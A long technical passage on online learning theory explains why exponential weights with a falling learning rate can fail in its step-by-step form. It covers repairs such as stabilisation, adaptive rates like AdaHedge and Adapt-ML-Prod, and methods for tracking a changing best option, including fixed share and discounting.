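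Multiplying the rate 1/√t by a constant would not help, because it changes the early lead and the later corrections in the same proportion. The rates 1/√t over the first n rounds add up to about 2√n, so a lead that took n rounds to build lasts until about round 4n, when the regret is about 50% of the rounds so far. The step-by-step learner does worse on costs of this kind when the rate falls faster. With η_t = t^(−1/4), the lead lasts until about round 2.5n and the regret is then about 21% of the rounds so far. With t^(−3/4), it lasts until about round 16n and the regret is about 88%.

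### The theorem

Orabona and Pál (2016) proved in *Scale-Free Online Learning* that, for any game of T ≥ 120 rounds with at least two options, there is a sequence of costs on which the step-by-step form has regret of at least T/6. Their learner's rate is 1 divided by the square root of a running sum of the squares of each round's largest cost in size. In their construction that cost always has size 1, so the rate after t rounds is 1/√t.

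In the proof, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, option A costs 0 and option B costs 1 for the first T/3 rounds, and then they swap for the rest of the game. The rates add up to about 1.15√T over the first third and 0.85√T over the other two thirds, so the later rounds can't cancel the earlier ones. Orabona and Pál show that A's weight stays at least four times B's to the end, a step that requires T to be at least 120. The learner therefore gives B a probability of at most 1/5, and its expected cost is at least 4/5 per round over the last 2T/3 rounds, or 8T/15. B's total cost is T/3, so the regret is at least T/5, and the bound of T/6 leaves room for rounding. For large T the learner stays almost entirely on A, and its regret is close to T/3.

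An adversary can do this with a sequence of costs that it fixes in advance and that changes only once. Boone and Mertikopoulos use the step-by-step form in their research on games, so the total-score guarantee doesn't carry over to their players when those players use exponential weights with a falling rate.

### Why the learner can't get back in time

The usual proof for the step-by-step form uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the learner's probabilities are from the option it should have chosen. When the comparator puts all its probability on option B, the divergence is ln(1/p(t,B)). It starts at ln K if the learner spreads its probability evenly over K options, and it has no upper limit because p(t,B) can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, it starts at 0.69 and reaches 98.5 after 2,500 rounds.

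Let D_t be this divergence in round t. In the step-by-step form, the learner's mix loss minus B's cost in round t is exactly (D_t − D_{t+1})/η_t, and the learner's expected cost exceeds the mix loss by at most η_t/8. With a constant rate, the differences cancel when summed, leaving at most D_1/η, or (ln K)/η. With a falling rate, each drop in the rate adds a term, D_t × (1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}). In the example these terms add up to about 4,860, which is nearly all of the regret. McMahan's bound for the step-by-step form has the same structure, in that it contains the comparator's distance from every point the learner has visited.

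The total-score learner also ends up far from B, at a distance of 50 after 2,500 rounds. But each drop in its rate shrinks the old lead along with everything else, which moves the learner back towards an even spread. Its bound contains only the distance from the starting point.

The step-by-step form is safe if the distance has an upper limit. Gradient descent, which moves a point downhill by a step proportional to the slope, uses ordinary distance, which is limited in any bounded region. For a region of radius R and slopes of at most G, McMahan's bounds are about 1.41 × RG√T for the total-score form and 2.83 × RG√T for the step-by-step form. He attributes the gap mostly to a loose estimate of the distance. The same reasoning does not cover exponential weights, because probabilities lie in a region that is bounded in ordinary distance but not in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

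Gradient descent also fails when the region has no boundary. In Orabona and Pál's example, the learner can choose any number w, and each round costs −w in the first half and +w in the second. With steps of 1/√t and T = 10,000, the learner reaches about 140 and is still at 81 after the last round, whereas equal steps would return it to zero. For T of at least 42, its regret against always choosing 0 is at least T^(3/2)/20. This grows faster than T because the cost of a round grows with the learner's distance from zero.

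### Mixing in the starting point

Fang and colleagues repair the step-by-step form with a method they call stabilisation. After each update, the learner moves slightly back towards its starting point, the even spread, because that is the one point known to be fairly close to every option, at a distance of ln K. The updated point keeps a share of η_{t+1}/η_t, and the starting point makes up the remaining 1 − η_{t+1}/η_t. At η_t = 1/√t, the starting point's share is about 1/(2t), or 0.02% in round 2,500.

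The proof depends on the size of that share. Mixing the probabilities in these proportions gives a new divergence D_{t+1} of at most η_{t+1}/η_t times the divergence just after the update, plus (1 − η_{t+1}/η_t) × ln K. Dividing by η_{t+1} turns the first part into the divergence just after the update divided by η_t, so these terms cancel in the sum. The second part becomes (1/η_{t+1} − 1/η_t) × ln K, which adds up to at most (ln K)/η_{T+1} over the whole game. The extra term in each round now contains ln K instead of a distance that can grow without limit. With η_t = 2√(ln K/t), regret is again at most √(T ln K) at every T, the same bound as for the total-score form.

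The learner can mix by averaging the probabilities, or by averaging their logarithms and then rescaling. For exponential weights that start from an even spread, averaging the logarithms reproduces the total-score form exactly. The starting logarithms are the same for every option, so they drop out when the learner rescales, and mixing only multiplies each stored logarithm by η_{t+1}/η_t. If the stored number was −η_t × L(t−1,i), then subtracting η_t × c(t,i) and multiplying by η_{t+1}/η_t gives −η_{t+1} × L(t,i), which is the total-score formula for the next round. Fang and colleagues show that the two forms match more generally whenever the learner's points never touch the edge of the allowed region. Exponential weights meets this condition because no probability reaches zero. Gradient descent that stops at a boundary may not meet it, and there the two forms can choose different points while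 sharing the same regret bound.

Averaging the probabilities gives a different learner with the same regret bound. In the 10,000-round example, it keeps B's probability near 0.005 during the first 2,500 rounds instead of letting it fall to 10^(−43). It then moves to B within about 240 rounds of the change, while a learner that averages logarithms does not move until round 5,001. Averaging the probabilities gives a total cost of about 290, so the regret is about −2,200. The regret bound does not guarantee this performance.

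Fang and colleagues also show that the doubling trick is an extreme case of stabilisation. The learner mixes in none of the starting point during a block, then returns fully to it at the end.

### When the rate depends on the costs

Orseau and Hutter (2021), in *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning*, extend the repair to rates that the learner computes as it goes. Their bound on regret has one part that grows as the rate falls and another that grows as it rises. Isotuning sets the rate after each round to keep the two parts equal. The learner adds the round's contribution δ_t to a running total Δ_t of the second part and uses a constant divided by Δ_t as its rate. They prove that the resulting bound is within a factor of two of the bound that the best constant rate would have given for the same observed quantities.

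After each update, the learner averages the updated point, with weight Δ_{t−1}/Δ_t, and the starting point, with weight δ_t/Δ_t. Since the rate is a constant divided by Δ_t, the weight on the updated point equals the new rate divided by the old one, so this correction is the same as averaging the probabilities in Fang and colleagues' method. Orseau and Hutter trace it to Fixed Share, a rule that Herbster and Warmuth designed for following the best option when it changes. This explains why the learner that averages probabilities moved so early in the example.

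In Orseau and Hutter's version of the step-by-step form, the learner also ignores a round's costs if that round's contribution would exceed the sum of all earlier ones. It still lowers its rate and mixes in the starting point, which then makes up more than half of the mixture. They point out that neither of Orabona and Pál's counterexamples applies to the corrected algorithm. Orseau and Hutter's proof needs the divergence to be convex in the learner's position, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared distance both are. Fang and colleagues' method of averaging logarithms doesn't need this condition.

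### What to do in code

The mistake is easiest to make when editing a working program that multiplies weights by exp(−η × c), which is correct for a constant rate, and replacing η with 1/√t. The program still runs, and it still does well on costs whose best option never changes. In the example above, it looks fine for the first 2,500 rounds.

The simplest safe design stores each option's raw total cost and applies the current rate only when computing probabilities. It computes exp(−η_t × (L(t−1,i) − the lowest total)) for each option and divides by the sum. Subtracting the lowest total doesn't change the probabilities, and it keeps the weight of the option with the lowest total at 1, so the sum never becomes zero.

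A program that must store weights can get the total-score form by raising every weight to the power η_{t+1}/η_t after each update and then rescaling. If the rate depends on the costs, the program has to compute η_{t+1} before this step.

Stored weights can also be rounded to zero. To save time, some programs that use 32-bit arithmetic replace any positive number smaller than about 10^(−38) with zero. With η_t = 1/√t and no repair, the stored probability of an option that costs 1 more than its rival in every round falls below that limit after about 1,970 rounds. Multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so such a program will never choose that option again, whatever the later costs are.

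When the rate depends only on the round number, the error can be caught by running the program on the same list of costs in two different orders and comparing the probabilities it gives for the next round. A total-score program gives the same probabilities both times, apart from rounding. In the example, A and B have equal totals after 5,000 rounds, but the step-by-step form favours A by a factor of about 10^25. Swapping the two halves would make it favour B by the same factor.

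## Do rates set from the observed costs do better than rates set by the clock?

A clock-based rate of 2√(ln K/t) falls at the same speed whatever the costs are, while a data-dependent rate falls only as fast as the costs seen so far require. Good data-dependent rules guarantee about the same worst-case regret as the clock-based rate, and they do far better on some easy costs. Their advantage is narrower than researchers long assumed, because the clock-based rate also does well on many easy costs.

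### Rates set from total cost or variance

The proof of the worst-case bound allows η_t/8 in each round for the overshoot, the amount by which the learner's expected cost exceeds the mix loss. This is often more than needed. The overshoot is also at most η_t/2 times the learner's expected cost in that round, because e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 when x is not negative, and the square of a cost between 0 and 1 is no larger than the cost itself. A learner with low expected costs can therefore use a higher rate.

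Suppose there are K = 10 options and 10,000 rounds, and the best option's total cost is 100. A constant rate of √(2 ln K/100), or 0.21, guarantees a regret of at most about 24. The constant rate set for the worst case, 0.043, guarantees a regret of at most about 107.

A learner can't know the best option's final score in advance, so in 2002 Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile proposed "self-confident" rates, which use the lowest score so far instead. The rate in round t is roughly √(ln K) divided by the square root of that score. The main term of the resulting bound is 2.83 × √(L* ln K), where L* is the best option's final score. In the example this is 43, compared with 152 for the clock-based rate. If L* were 5,000, it would be 303, a worse guarantee than the clock-based one.

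The self-confident rate also reacts to changes that don't affect how the options compare. Suppose all costs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the adversary adds 0.5 to every option's cost in every round. The differences between options stay the same, but the lowest score rises by an extra 0.5 per round, so the rate drops.

Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, avoid this by setting the rate from the variance of the costs under the learner's probabilities. With two options that cost 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 if the learner splits its probability evenly and 0.0099 if it puts 0.99 on one of them. Let V_t be the sum of these variances over the first t rounds. The rate in round t is the smaller of 1 and 1.07 × √(ln K/V_{t−1}), and the regret after T rounds is at most 4√(V_T ln K) + 2 ln K + ½.

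V_T is small if the options cost nearly the same in most rounds, or if the learner soon puts almost all its probability on one option and stays there. It never exceeds T/4, so the main term is at most 2√(T ln K), twice the clock-based guarantee. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that if the learner draws one option per round, its actual cost differs from its expected cost by an amount of order √V_T, up to a logarithmic factor.

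### AdaHedge by hand

After each round the learner can compute the overshoot exactly, so it does not need a bound on it. AdaHedge, the method of de Rooij and colleagues, adds up the actual overshoots and sets

η_t = (ln K)/Γ_{t−1},

where Γ_{t−1} is the total overshoot in the first t−1 rounds. This total never falls, so the rate never rises, as the proof for falling rates requires. In round 1 the total is zero and the rate is infinite, which means that the learner splits its probability evenly among the options with the lowest score. An earlier version, *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), restarted with half the rate whenever the total overshoot had used up a budget.

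In the first worked example, option A costs 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, B costs 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, and C always costs ½. The learner's expected cost in round 1 is 0.5. At an infinite rate, the mix loss is the rise in the lowest score, which is 0 because B cost nothing. The overshoot is therefore 0.5, so the rate for round 2 is (ln 3)/0.5 = 2.20. The scores 1, 0 and ½ then give weights of 0.11, 1 and 0.33, and the calculation repeats for round 2.

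| Round | Rate | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected cost | Mix loss | Overshoot | Total overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.08, 0.69, 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.58, 0.14, 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 0.74, 0.06, 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

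If A keeps costing nothing, the overshoot shrinks by almost half each round, the total levels off near 0.95, and the rate settles at about 1.16. The clock-based rate 2√(ln 3/t) would fall to 0.021 by round 10,000.

The total overshoot Γ_T also limits the regret. The mix losses add up to at most the best score plus (ln K)/η_T, and for AdaHedge (ln K)/η_T equals Γ_{T−1}. The learner's expected cost exceeds the sum of the mix losses by Γ_T, so its regret is at most Γ_{T−1} + Γ_T, which is at most 2Γ_T. In the example, the regret is 1.25 after five rounds and can never exceed 1.9.

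The total overshoot cannot grow quickly, whatever the adversary does. If δ_t is the overshoot in round t, the square of the total rises in that round by 2δ_t × Γ_{t−1} + δ_t². Since Γ_{t−1} is (ln K)/η_t and δ_t is at most η_t/8, the first term is at most (ln K)/4. Adding up the rounds gives Γ_T² ≤ (T ln K)/4 + Γ_T, so the regret is at most √(T ln K) + 2, which is 2 more than the clock-based guarantee. If every round produces nearly the largest possible overshoot, AdaHedge's rate comes close to the clock-based rate, 2√(ln K/t).

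De Rooij and colleagues use the variance of the costs in place of the constant 1/8 and get a regret of at most 2√(V_T ln K) + (4/3) ln K + 2. The main term is half that of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. They also derive a bound that depends only on the costs:

R_T ≤ 2√(ln K × L*(T − L*)/T) + (16/3) ln K + 2.

For ten options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 44 if the best option's final score is either 100 or 9,900, and 166 in the hardest case, a score of 5,000.

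Multiplying all costs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every option's cost in a round, doesn't change AdaHedge's probabilities. AdaHedge can therefore run on costs in dollars or cents without being given their range, whereas the clock-based guarantee needs costs scaled to between 0 and 1.

### When AdaHedge lowers its rate for nothing

A few difficult early rounds, whether due to chance or falsified costs, permanently lower AdaHedge's rate. A lower rate spreads the probabilities more evenly, which can make later overshoots larger than at a high rate and so lower the rate further. De Rooij and colleagues demonstrate this feedback with two options over 1,000 rounds. After a hand-picked first round, exactly one option costs 1 in each round, and the better option's lead follows a path set in advance.

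In one experiment, the leading option's advantage in total cost alternates between 1 and 2. When the lead is 2, the leader costs 1 in the next round, and when the lead is 1, the other option does. A learner with a finite rate favours the leader slightly more when the lead is 2, just before the leader costs 1, so its regret grows. Every two rounds add 0.15 to its regret at a constant rate of 1, 0.007 at a rate of 5, and 0.025 at a rate of 0.1. Always choosing the current leader gives a total regret of ½. AdaHedge's rate is 1.39 in round 2 and can only fall after that, and its regret ends up close to the worst-case bound.

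In two other experiments, one option's lead grows slowly. When the lead grows like t^0.4, the final scores are 508 and 492, and AdaHedge never concentrates on the better option. When it grows like t^0.6, the final scores are 532 and 468, and AdaHedge's regret stops growing. AdaHedge's learning rate falls roughly like 1/√t in such games, so the product of the rate and the lead grows only if the lead grows faster than √t. Clock-based rates of order 1/√t have the same limitation.

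De Rooij and colleagues' remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between an infinite rate and AdaHedge's rate, switching whenever the overshoot accumulated under one becomes too large relative to that under the other. Its regret is at most 5.64 times the regret of always following the leader, plus 4.64. Its worst-case guarantee is much weaker than AdaHedge's. In the hardest case with ten options and 10,000 rounds, the bound on regret is 529 for FlipFlop and 166 for AdaHedge.

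### A separate rate for each option

A learner with a single rate has the same guarantee for every option. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) gives each option i its own rate η_i. The proof is short when these rates are constant. Let r(t,i) be the learner's expected cost in round t minus the cost of option i. The learner starts with equal weights that sum to 1. In each round it chooses option i with probability proportional to η_i times that option's weight, and afterwards it multiplies each option i's weight by 1 + η_i × r(t,i).

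With these probabilities, the changes in the weights cancel exactly, so the weights always add up to 1 and none can exceed 1. A weight can only stay below 1 if the regret is limited. Because ln(1+x) is at least x − x² for x ≥ −½, the logarithm of option i's final weight is at least −ln K + η_i × R_i − η_i² × Q_i, where R_i is the regret against option i and Q_i is the sum of the squares of r(t,i). This must be at most 0, so for rates up to ½,

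R_i ≤ (ln K)/η_i + η_i × Q_i.

The best rate for option i would give a regret bound of 2√(Q_i ln K), but Q_i is known only at the end. Gaillard and colleagues' full method, Adapt-ML-Prod, instead sets the rate to the smaller of ½ and √(ln K/(1 + Q_i so far)). Whenever an option's rate falls, the learner raises that option's weight to the power of the new rate divided by the old one, the same correction that repaired stored weights in the step-by-step form. Here the power differs between options, so the weights no longer add up to exactly 1. Gaillard and colleagues show that this adds to the bound only a term that grows like ln ln T.

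Q_i is small whenever the learner's cost stays close to option i's, even if both costs are high or variable. But the constants in the guarantee are large. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, it is about 6.5√(1 + Q_i) + 20, which is below the clock-based guarantee of 152 only if Q_i is less than about 400. That requires the learner's cost to differ from option i's by less than 0.2 in a typical round.

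Separate rates help most when options are not always available. A forecaster might make predictions only for weekends, or attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each prediction, and the learner's regret against that forecaster weights each round by the confidence. Gaillard and colleagues prove that this regret is at most of order √(ln K × the sum of the squared confidences). If a forecaster halves all its confidences, this bound halves, whereas the best earlier bound fell only by a factor of √2.

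Two related methods avoid settling on a single rate. Squint (Koolen and van Erven, 2015) averages over a range of rates, and Mourtada and Gaïffas list it with Adapt-ML-Prod as having the same type of guarantee. "Learning the Learning Rate" (Koolen, van Erven and Grünwald, 2014) keeps a grid of rates and learns which of them to use. Its regret is within a logarithmic-type factor of the regret at the best rate in a wide range. De Rooij and colleagues had asked whether such a guarantee was possible.

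### The plain rate on easy costs

Mourtada and Gaïffas tested whether such rules are needed when the costs are random. They assume that each round's costs come from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds, and that one option's mean cost is lower than every other option's by at least a gap Δ. For three or more options, the plain rate 2√(ln K/t) then has a regret of at most

(4 ln K + 25)/Δ

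at every T, without the learner knowing Δ. This measures regret against the option with the lowest mean cost. Measuring it against whichever option turned out cheapest adds at most 1.1/Δ once T reaches 4(ln K)/Δ².

Their proof splits the game at about round 8(ln K)/Δ². Before that point, chance can still make another option look best, and the worst-case bound limits the regret to order (ln K)/Δ. Afterwards, the best option almost certainly leads by at least Δt/2 after t rounds, and the probability of choosing the others shrinks fast enough that later rounds add at most 25/Δ to the regret.

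The argument works because the learner settles on the best option at about the same time as the evidence for it becomes clear. The best option's expected lead of Δt overtakes the random fluctuations, which are of order √(t ln K), at around round (ln K)/Δ². At the same round, the plain rate multiplied by half that lead, which is Δ√(t ln K), reaches ln K, enough to outweigh the number of options. This holds for every value of Δ. A rate that falls much faster would leave the learner undecided after the evidence had become clear.

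The bound is loose for games of realistic length. With ten options and a gap of 0.1, it equals 342, and the worst-case bound √(T ln K) stays below 342 until about round 51,000. But no method can improve the bound's order. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that for every method there is a distribution with gap Δ on which its regret is at least (ln K)/(256Δ), if the game is long enough.

Neither a constant rate tuned to T nor the doubling trick has this property. Suppose there are ten options, one that always costs 0 and nine that always cost 1. The plain falling rate loses about 1.8 in total, however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, the constant rate √(8 ln K/T) loses about 54 and the doubling trick about 170, and both losses grow like √T. Mourtada and Gaïffas conclude that a learner should prefer the falling rate even when T is known.

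Four simulations compared five methods: the plain falling rate, the constant rate, the doubling trick, AdaHedge, and always following the leader. Results for the three random simulations are averages over 50 runs.

| Type of costs | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a gap | Ten options that cost 0 or 1, with mean costs of 0.3 (one), 0.4 (two) and 0.5 (seven) | The falling rate has a small regret that stops growing, close to AdaHedge and following the leader; the constant rate and doubling have regret of order √T |
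| Random, with a tie | Ten options that cost 0 or 1, with mean costs of 0.5 (two) and 0.7 (eight) | All five have regret of order √T because of chance, but the constant rate and doubling do worst |
| Random, with low costs | Ten options with mean costs of 0.04 (one), 0.08 (four) and 0.5 (five) | AdaHedge beats the plain falling rate |
| Fixed sequence | Three options: two alternate between 0 and 1 until round 80, after which one always costs 0 and the other 1; the third always costs ¾ | Following the leader loses heavily during the alternation; the constant rate and doubling lose an amount of order √T afterwards |

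The plain rate can do well even when the costs are not random. Suppose that from some round onwards one option leads every other by at least Δt. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that regret then stops growing for any exponential weights rule that has a worst-case guarantee of order √(T ln K) and a rate of at least a constant times √(ln K/t). The result covers data-dependent rules as well as the plain rate.

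### Where the plain rate falls behind

The plain rate does badly when the differences between options are small but reliable. For the rate 2√(ln K/t), Mourtada and Gaïffas give an example in which one option always costs 0 and each of the others costs √(ln K/T)/2 per round. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, that cost is 0.0076, so the best option's total cost is never more than 76 below the others', and the rate falls too low for the learner to strongly favor that option. In the last round, the learner still gives the nine worse options 47% of its probability, and its regret is about 49.

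AdaHedge's choices don't depend on the scale of the costs, so it behaves as if the nine options cost 1. It settles on the best option within a few rounds, and its regret is about 0.011. In general, the plain rate's regret on such inputs is at least √(T ln K)/6, while adaptive rules have regret of order ln K. The lower bound requires a different input for each T, because for any fixed difference in cost the plain rate's regret eventually stops growing.

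Something similar happens with random costs when good options behave almost alike. Suppose two spam filters disagree on one message in 1,000, and the better filter is right in three out of four disagreements. Their error rates differ by only 0.0005, so the plain rate needs more than a million messages to move to the better filter, and it makes about 1,200 more mistakes than that filter along the way. Because the filters agree on all other messages, there is very little noise to guard against, and a much higher rate would be safe.

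Statisticians capture this with the Bernstein condition, which requires the expected squared difference in cost between any option and the best one to be at most B times the expected difference. For the two filters, B is 2. Under this condition, rules with a guarantee like Adapt-ML-Prod's have regret of order B ln K, and Mourtada and Gaïffas cite a proof that AdaHedge benefits too. They also show that the plain rate's long-run regret depends only on the gap Δ, and is of order 1/Δ, apart from factors of ln K, on every random input with a unique best option.

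### Between random costs and an adversary

A learner can evaluate a bound in terms of variances or squared differences only after the game. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, argue that a guarantee should help someone choose a method beforehand, and point out that costs can vary a lot even when they come from one fixed distribution. They instead describe the adversary's freedom by a set of allowed distributions, unknown to the learner. In each round the adversary picks any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on the past. The costs are independent and identically distributed if the set contains a single distribution, and the adversary is unrestricted if it contains every distribution.

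An example in between is a stream of data from several sources, where an adversary decides which source supplies the next item. Only some options can be best for any mixture of the sources. Call these the effective options and let N be their number. Every other option's mean cost exceeds the best one's by at least Δ₀ under every allowed distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is of order

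√(T ln N) + (ln K)/Δ₀.

The plain rate achieves this when N is 1 or K. For values in between, even with only two effective options, its worst-case regret is still of order √(T ln K), because the rate depends on K, the total number of options.

Suppose there are a million options. Two of them alternate between costs of 0 and 1, and the rest always cost 1. The learner soon rules out the rest, but its rate η_t is still 7.43/√t, and overreacting to the alternating costs adds about η_t/8 to its cost per round. Over a million rounds, the extra cost is about 1,860. With a rate designed for two options, 1.67/√t, it would be about 420.

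AdaHedge does not help here because the overshoot is also about η_t/8 in every round, which brings its rate to the same 2√(ln K/t). Bilodeau and colleagues argue that Adapt-ML-Prod fails for the same reason, since each of its rates contains ln K. Setting the plain rate to 1/√t, without the factor for the number of options, gives regret of order (ln N)√T + (ln K)²/Δ₀. This adapts to N but is not optimal anywhere in the range.

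FTRL-CARE sets the rate according to how spread out the learner's current probabilities are, as measured by their entropy. The entropy is ln K when the probabilities are spread evenly over all K options and ln N when they are spread evenly over N of them. With the simplest constants, the rate in round t is 2√((entropy + 1)/t). Because the probabilities and the rate depend on each other, the program solves for both together in each round, and there is always exactly one solution. In the example with a million options, the entropy falls to about ln 2, the rate falls to 2.60/√t, and the loss from overreacting falls to about 650.

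FTRL-CARE is slightly worse than the plain rate when there is only one effective option, with (ln K)^(3/2) in place of ln K. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add Meta-CARE, which runs both learners and combines them with a third exponential weights rule that treats each learner as an option. Meta-CARE has the best possible order of regret for every N.

Rates set from the observed costs improve how regret depends on the number of options, but regret still grows like √T once N is 2 or more. The gain is therefore at most a factor of order √(ln K/ln N), which is about 4.5 for a million options with two effective ones. The constants are also large. The main term of FTRL-CARE's proven bound is 3√(T(ln N + 1)), which with two effective options is smaller than the plain rate's √(T ln K) only if there are more than about four million options. The formal proof that the plain rate falls short applies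 only with more than 10^25 options at the rate 2√(ln K/t), although the alternating example shows the same effect with a million.

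## Can the learner follow a best option that changes?

A learner can meet the regret guarantee from the earlier sections and still miss an obvious change. Suppose option A costs 0 and option B costs 1 for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, and then the costs swap. A comparator that switches from A to B after round 5,000 has a total cost of zero.

At that point A's score is 0 and B's is 5,000. A's score then rises by 1 per round, so it stays below B's until the last round ends. At any positive rate, a learner in the total-score form gives the option with the lower score at least half its probability. Its expected cost is therefore at least ½ in each of the last 5,000 rounds, and at least 2,500, or T/4, over the game.

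With the falling rate η_t = 2√(ln 2/t), the learner's total cost is about 4,960, far above that minimum, because B gets a noticeable share of the probability only in the last couple of hundred rounds. Its switching regret is also about 4,960, but its ordinary regret is about −40, since each option on its own costs 5,000. A higher rate would make the learner favor A more strongly, and a rate near zero would keep it close to an even split. AdaHedge has the same problem because it adjusts the rate but not the scores.

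### No total-score learner can track

Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2022), in *Parameter-free Mirror Descent*, prove that a wide class of learners can fail to follow a best option that changes. In their game the learner picks a number w between −1 and 1, the adversary picks a slope g, and the round costs g × w. The theorem covers learners that meet two conditions. The next number must depend only on the sum of the past slopes and on their sizes. The learner must also treat the two directions alike, picking a number that has the opposite sign to the sum and never moves back towards zero as the sum grows in size. For every even T, some sequence of slopes of size 1 gives such a learner a regret of at least T/2 against a comparator that moves a total distance of at most 2.

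The slope is +1 in the first half of the game and −1 in the second. The running sum of slopes is never negative, so the learner's number always lies between −1 and 0. Its cost is at least −1 per round in the first half and at least 0 per round in the second, for a total of at least −T/2. A comparator that plays −1 in the first half and +1 in the second has a total cost of −T, so the learner does worse by at least T/2. The corresponding figure in the example with two options is T/4 because costs there span a range of 1 instead of 2.

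The step-by-step form, which did badly with a falling rate earlier, has an advantage here if the learner's region is bounded. Suppose the learner runs gradient descent on the probability of B, moving it up or down by a fixed step of 0.0112 each round and stopping at 0 or 1. The probability reaches 0 after about 45 rounds, and the rest of the first 5,000 rounds don't change it. When the costs swap, the learner therefore needs only about 90 rounds to move the probability from 0 to 1. Its total cost in the one-switch game is about 57.

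Zinkevich proved in 2003 that, with step size η, the regret against a moving comparator is at most of order (1+P_T)/η + ηT, where P_T is the comparator's path length and T is the number of rounds (recalled in Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025, *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*). For two options, his argument gives a bound of √((S+¼)T) with the best step size, where S is the number of times the comparator switches. For one switch in 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 112.

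Exponential weights has no such edge, because its probabilities approach zero without reaching it. At a constant rate its two forms are the same rule, so both fail. Gradient descent is a poor substitute when the number of options K is large, because its bound grows like √K instead of √(ln K). The remedies below keep exponential weights but change what it retains from past rounds.

### Fixed share

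Fixed share, the method of Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adds one step to exponential weights. After the usual update, the learner takes a small share α of the total probability and spreads it evenly over all K options:

p(t+1,i) = (1−α) × (updated probability of i) + α/K.

No option's probability can then fall below α/K, however badly it has done. The learner still stores only one weight per option.

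Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a short proof of its guarantee. Like the proof for the step-by-step form, it follows ln(1/p), where p is the learner's probability for the option that the comparator currently uses, and bounds each round's regret by the fall in that quantity during the update, divided by η, plus η/8. The falls can add up to no more than the starting value plus all the rises. The starting value is ln K. Each sharing step can raise the quantity by at most ln(1/(1−α)). At a switch, the comparator moves to an option that has a probability of at least α/K, so the new value is at most ln(K/α). With S switches, the switching regret is therefore at most

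[ln K + S × ln(K/α) + (T−1−S) × ln(1/(1−α))]/η + ηT/8.

The best share is α = S/(T−1), the fraction of rounds in which the comparator switches. The bound then becomes

[(S+1) ln K + (T−1) × H(S/(T−1))]/η + ηT/8,

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x) is the binary entropy.

In the one-switch game, the bracket is 1.39 + 10.21 = 11.60, so the best rate is √(8 × 11.60/10,000) = 0.096 and the bound is about 241. The learner does better than that, with a total cost of about 85. When the costs swap, it still has a probability of about 0.0005 on B, and it reaches an even split after about 71 rounds. For the total-score learner with the falling rate, ln(1/p) for option B is 118 when the costs swap. Under fixed share, it can never exceed 9.9.

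The bracket can be read as a count of schedules. A comparator with S switches follows one schedule, which fixes the option for each stretch and the round of each switch. With one switch, two options and 10,000 rounds, there are 19,998 schedules. If the learner ran exponential weights with every schedule as a separate option, its bound would be √(½ × T × ln 19,998), or about 223. Fixed share gets close to this with two weights instead of 19,998. Most of the bound comes from not knowing when the switch will happen. A learner that knew could restart at that moment, and its bound would be 83.

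Tracking also needs a higher learning rate. The best constant rate in this game is 0.024 for a fixed comparator, a quarter of fixed share's 0.096, and the best rate rises with S. When S is large, the bound per round is about √(½ × (S/T) × (ln K + ln(eT/S))), which goes to zero exactly when the fraction of rounds with a switch does. Against the coin-tossing adversary, no learner can track a comparator if that fraction doesn't go to zero, so well-tuned fixed share tracks whenever tracking is possible.

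### Sharing with a falling rate

A learning rate that falls as 1/√t can also follow a changing best option, but only if the changes are rare. The probability-averaging repair of Fang and colleagues is the fixed-share method with a share that falls over time. With the rate 2√(ln 2/t), its total cost in the one-switch game is roughly 265.

Gokcesu and Kozat (2022), in *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice*, analyse the same kind of update with a share of 1/(t+1) and learning rates that never increase. Each switch adds ln(KT)/η_T to their regret bound. When η_T is of order 1/√T, this is of order √T × ln T. The regret per round therefore goes to zero if the number of switches, S, grows more slowly than √T/ln T.

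The decay that removes regret against a fixed option also makes the learner too slow to follow a best option that changes often. Suppose the better of two options changes every 100 rounds. Near round 10,000, the rate 1/√t is about 0.01. Within one stretch, an option can gain a lead of at most 100, which at this rate moves the log odds between the options by about 1. The learner's probabilities swing between roughly 0.38 and 0.62 and lag behind the changes, so its expected cost is about ½ per round, the same as if it had ignored the costs. Fixed share with a higher constant rate would switch to the better option within each stretch.

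### Discounting old costs

The learner can instead multiply every score by a factor β slightly below 1 in each round, so that older costs count less. The weights on past costs add up to about 1/(1−β), which can be treated as the length of the learner's memory. For β = 0.99, that is 100 rounds. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010) gives a version of exponential weights for these discounted scores.

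If A costs 0 and B costs 1 for a long stretch, A's lead levels off at about 1/(1−β). If the costs then swap, the lead after n more rounds is (2β^n − 1)/(1−β), which reaches zero when β^n = ½, after about ln 2/(1−β) rounds. With β = 0.99, this takes 69 rounds, regardless of the learning rate or the length of the first stretch.

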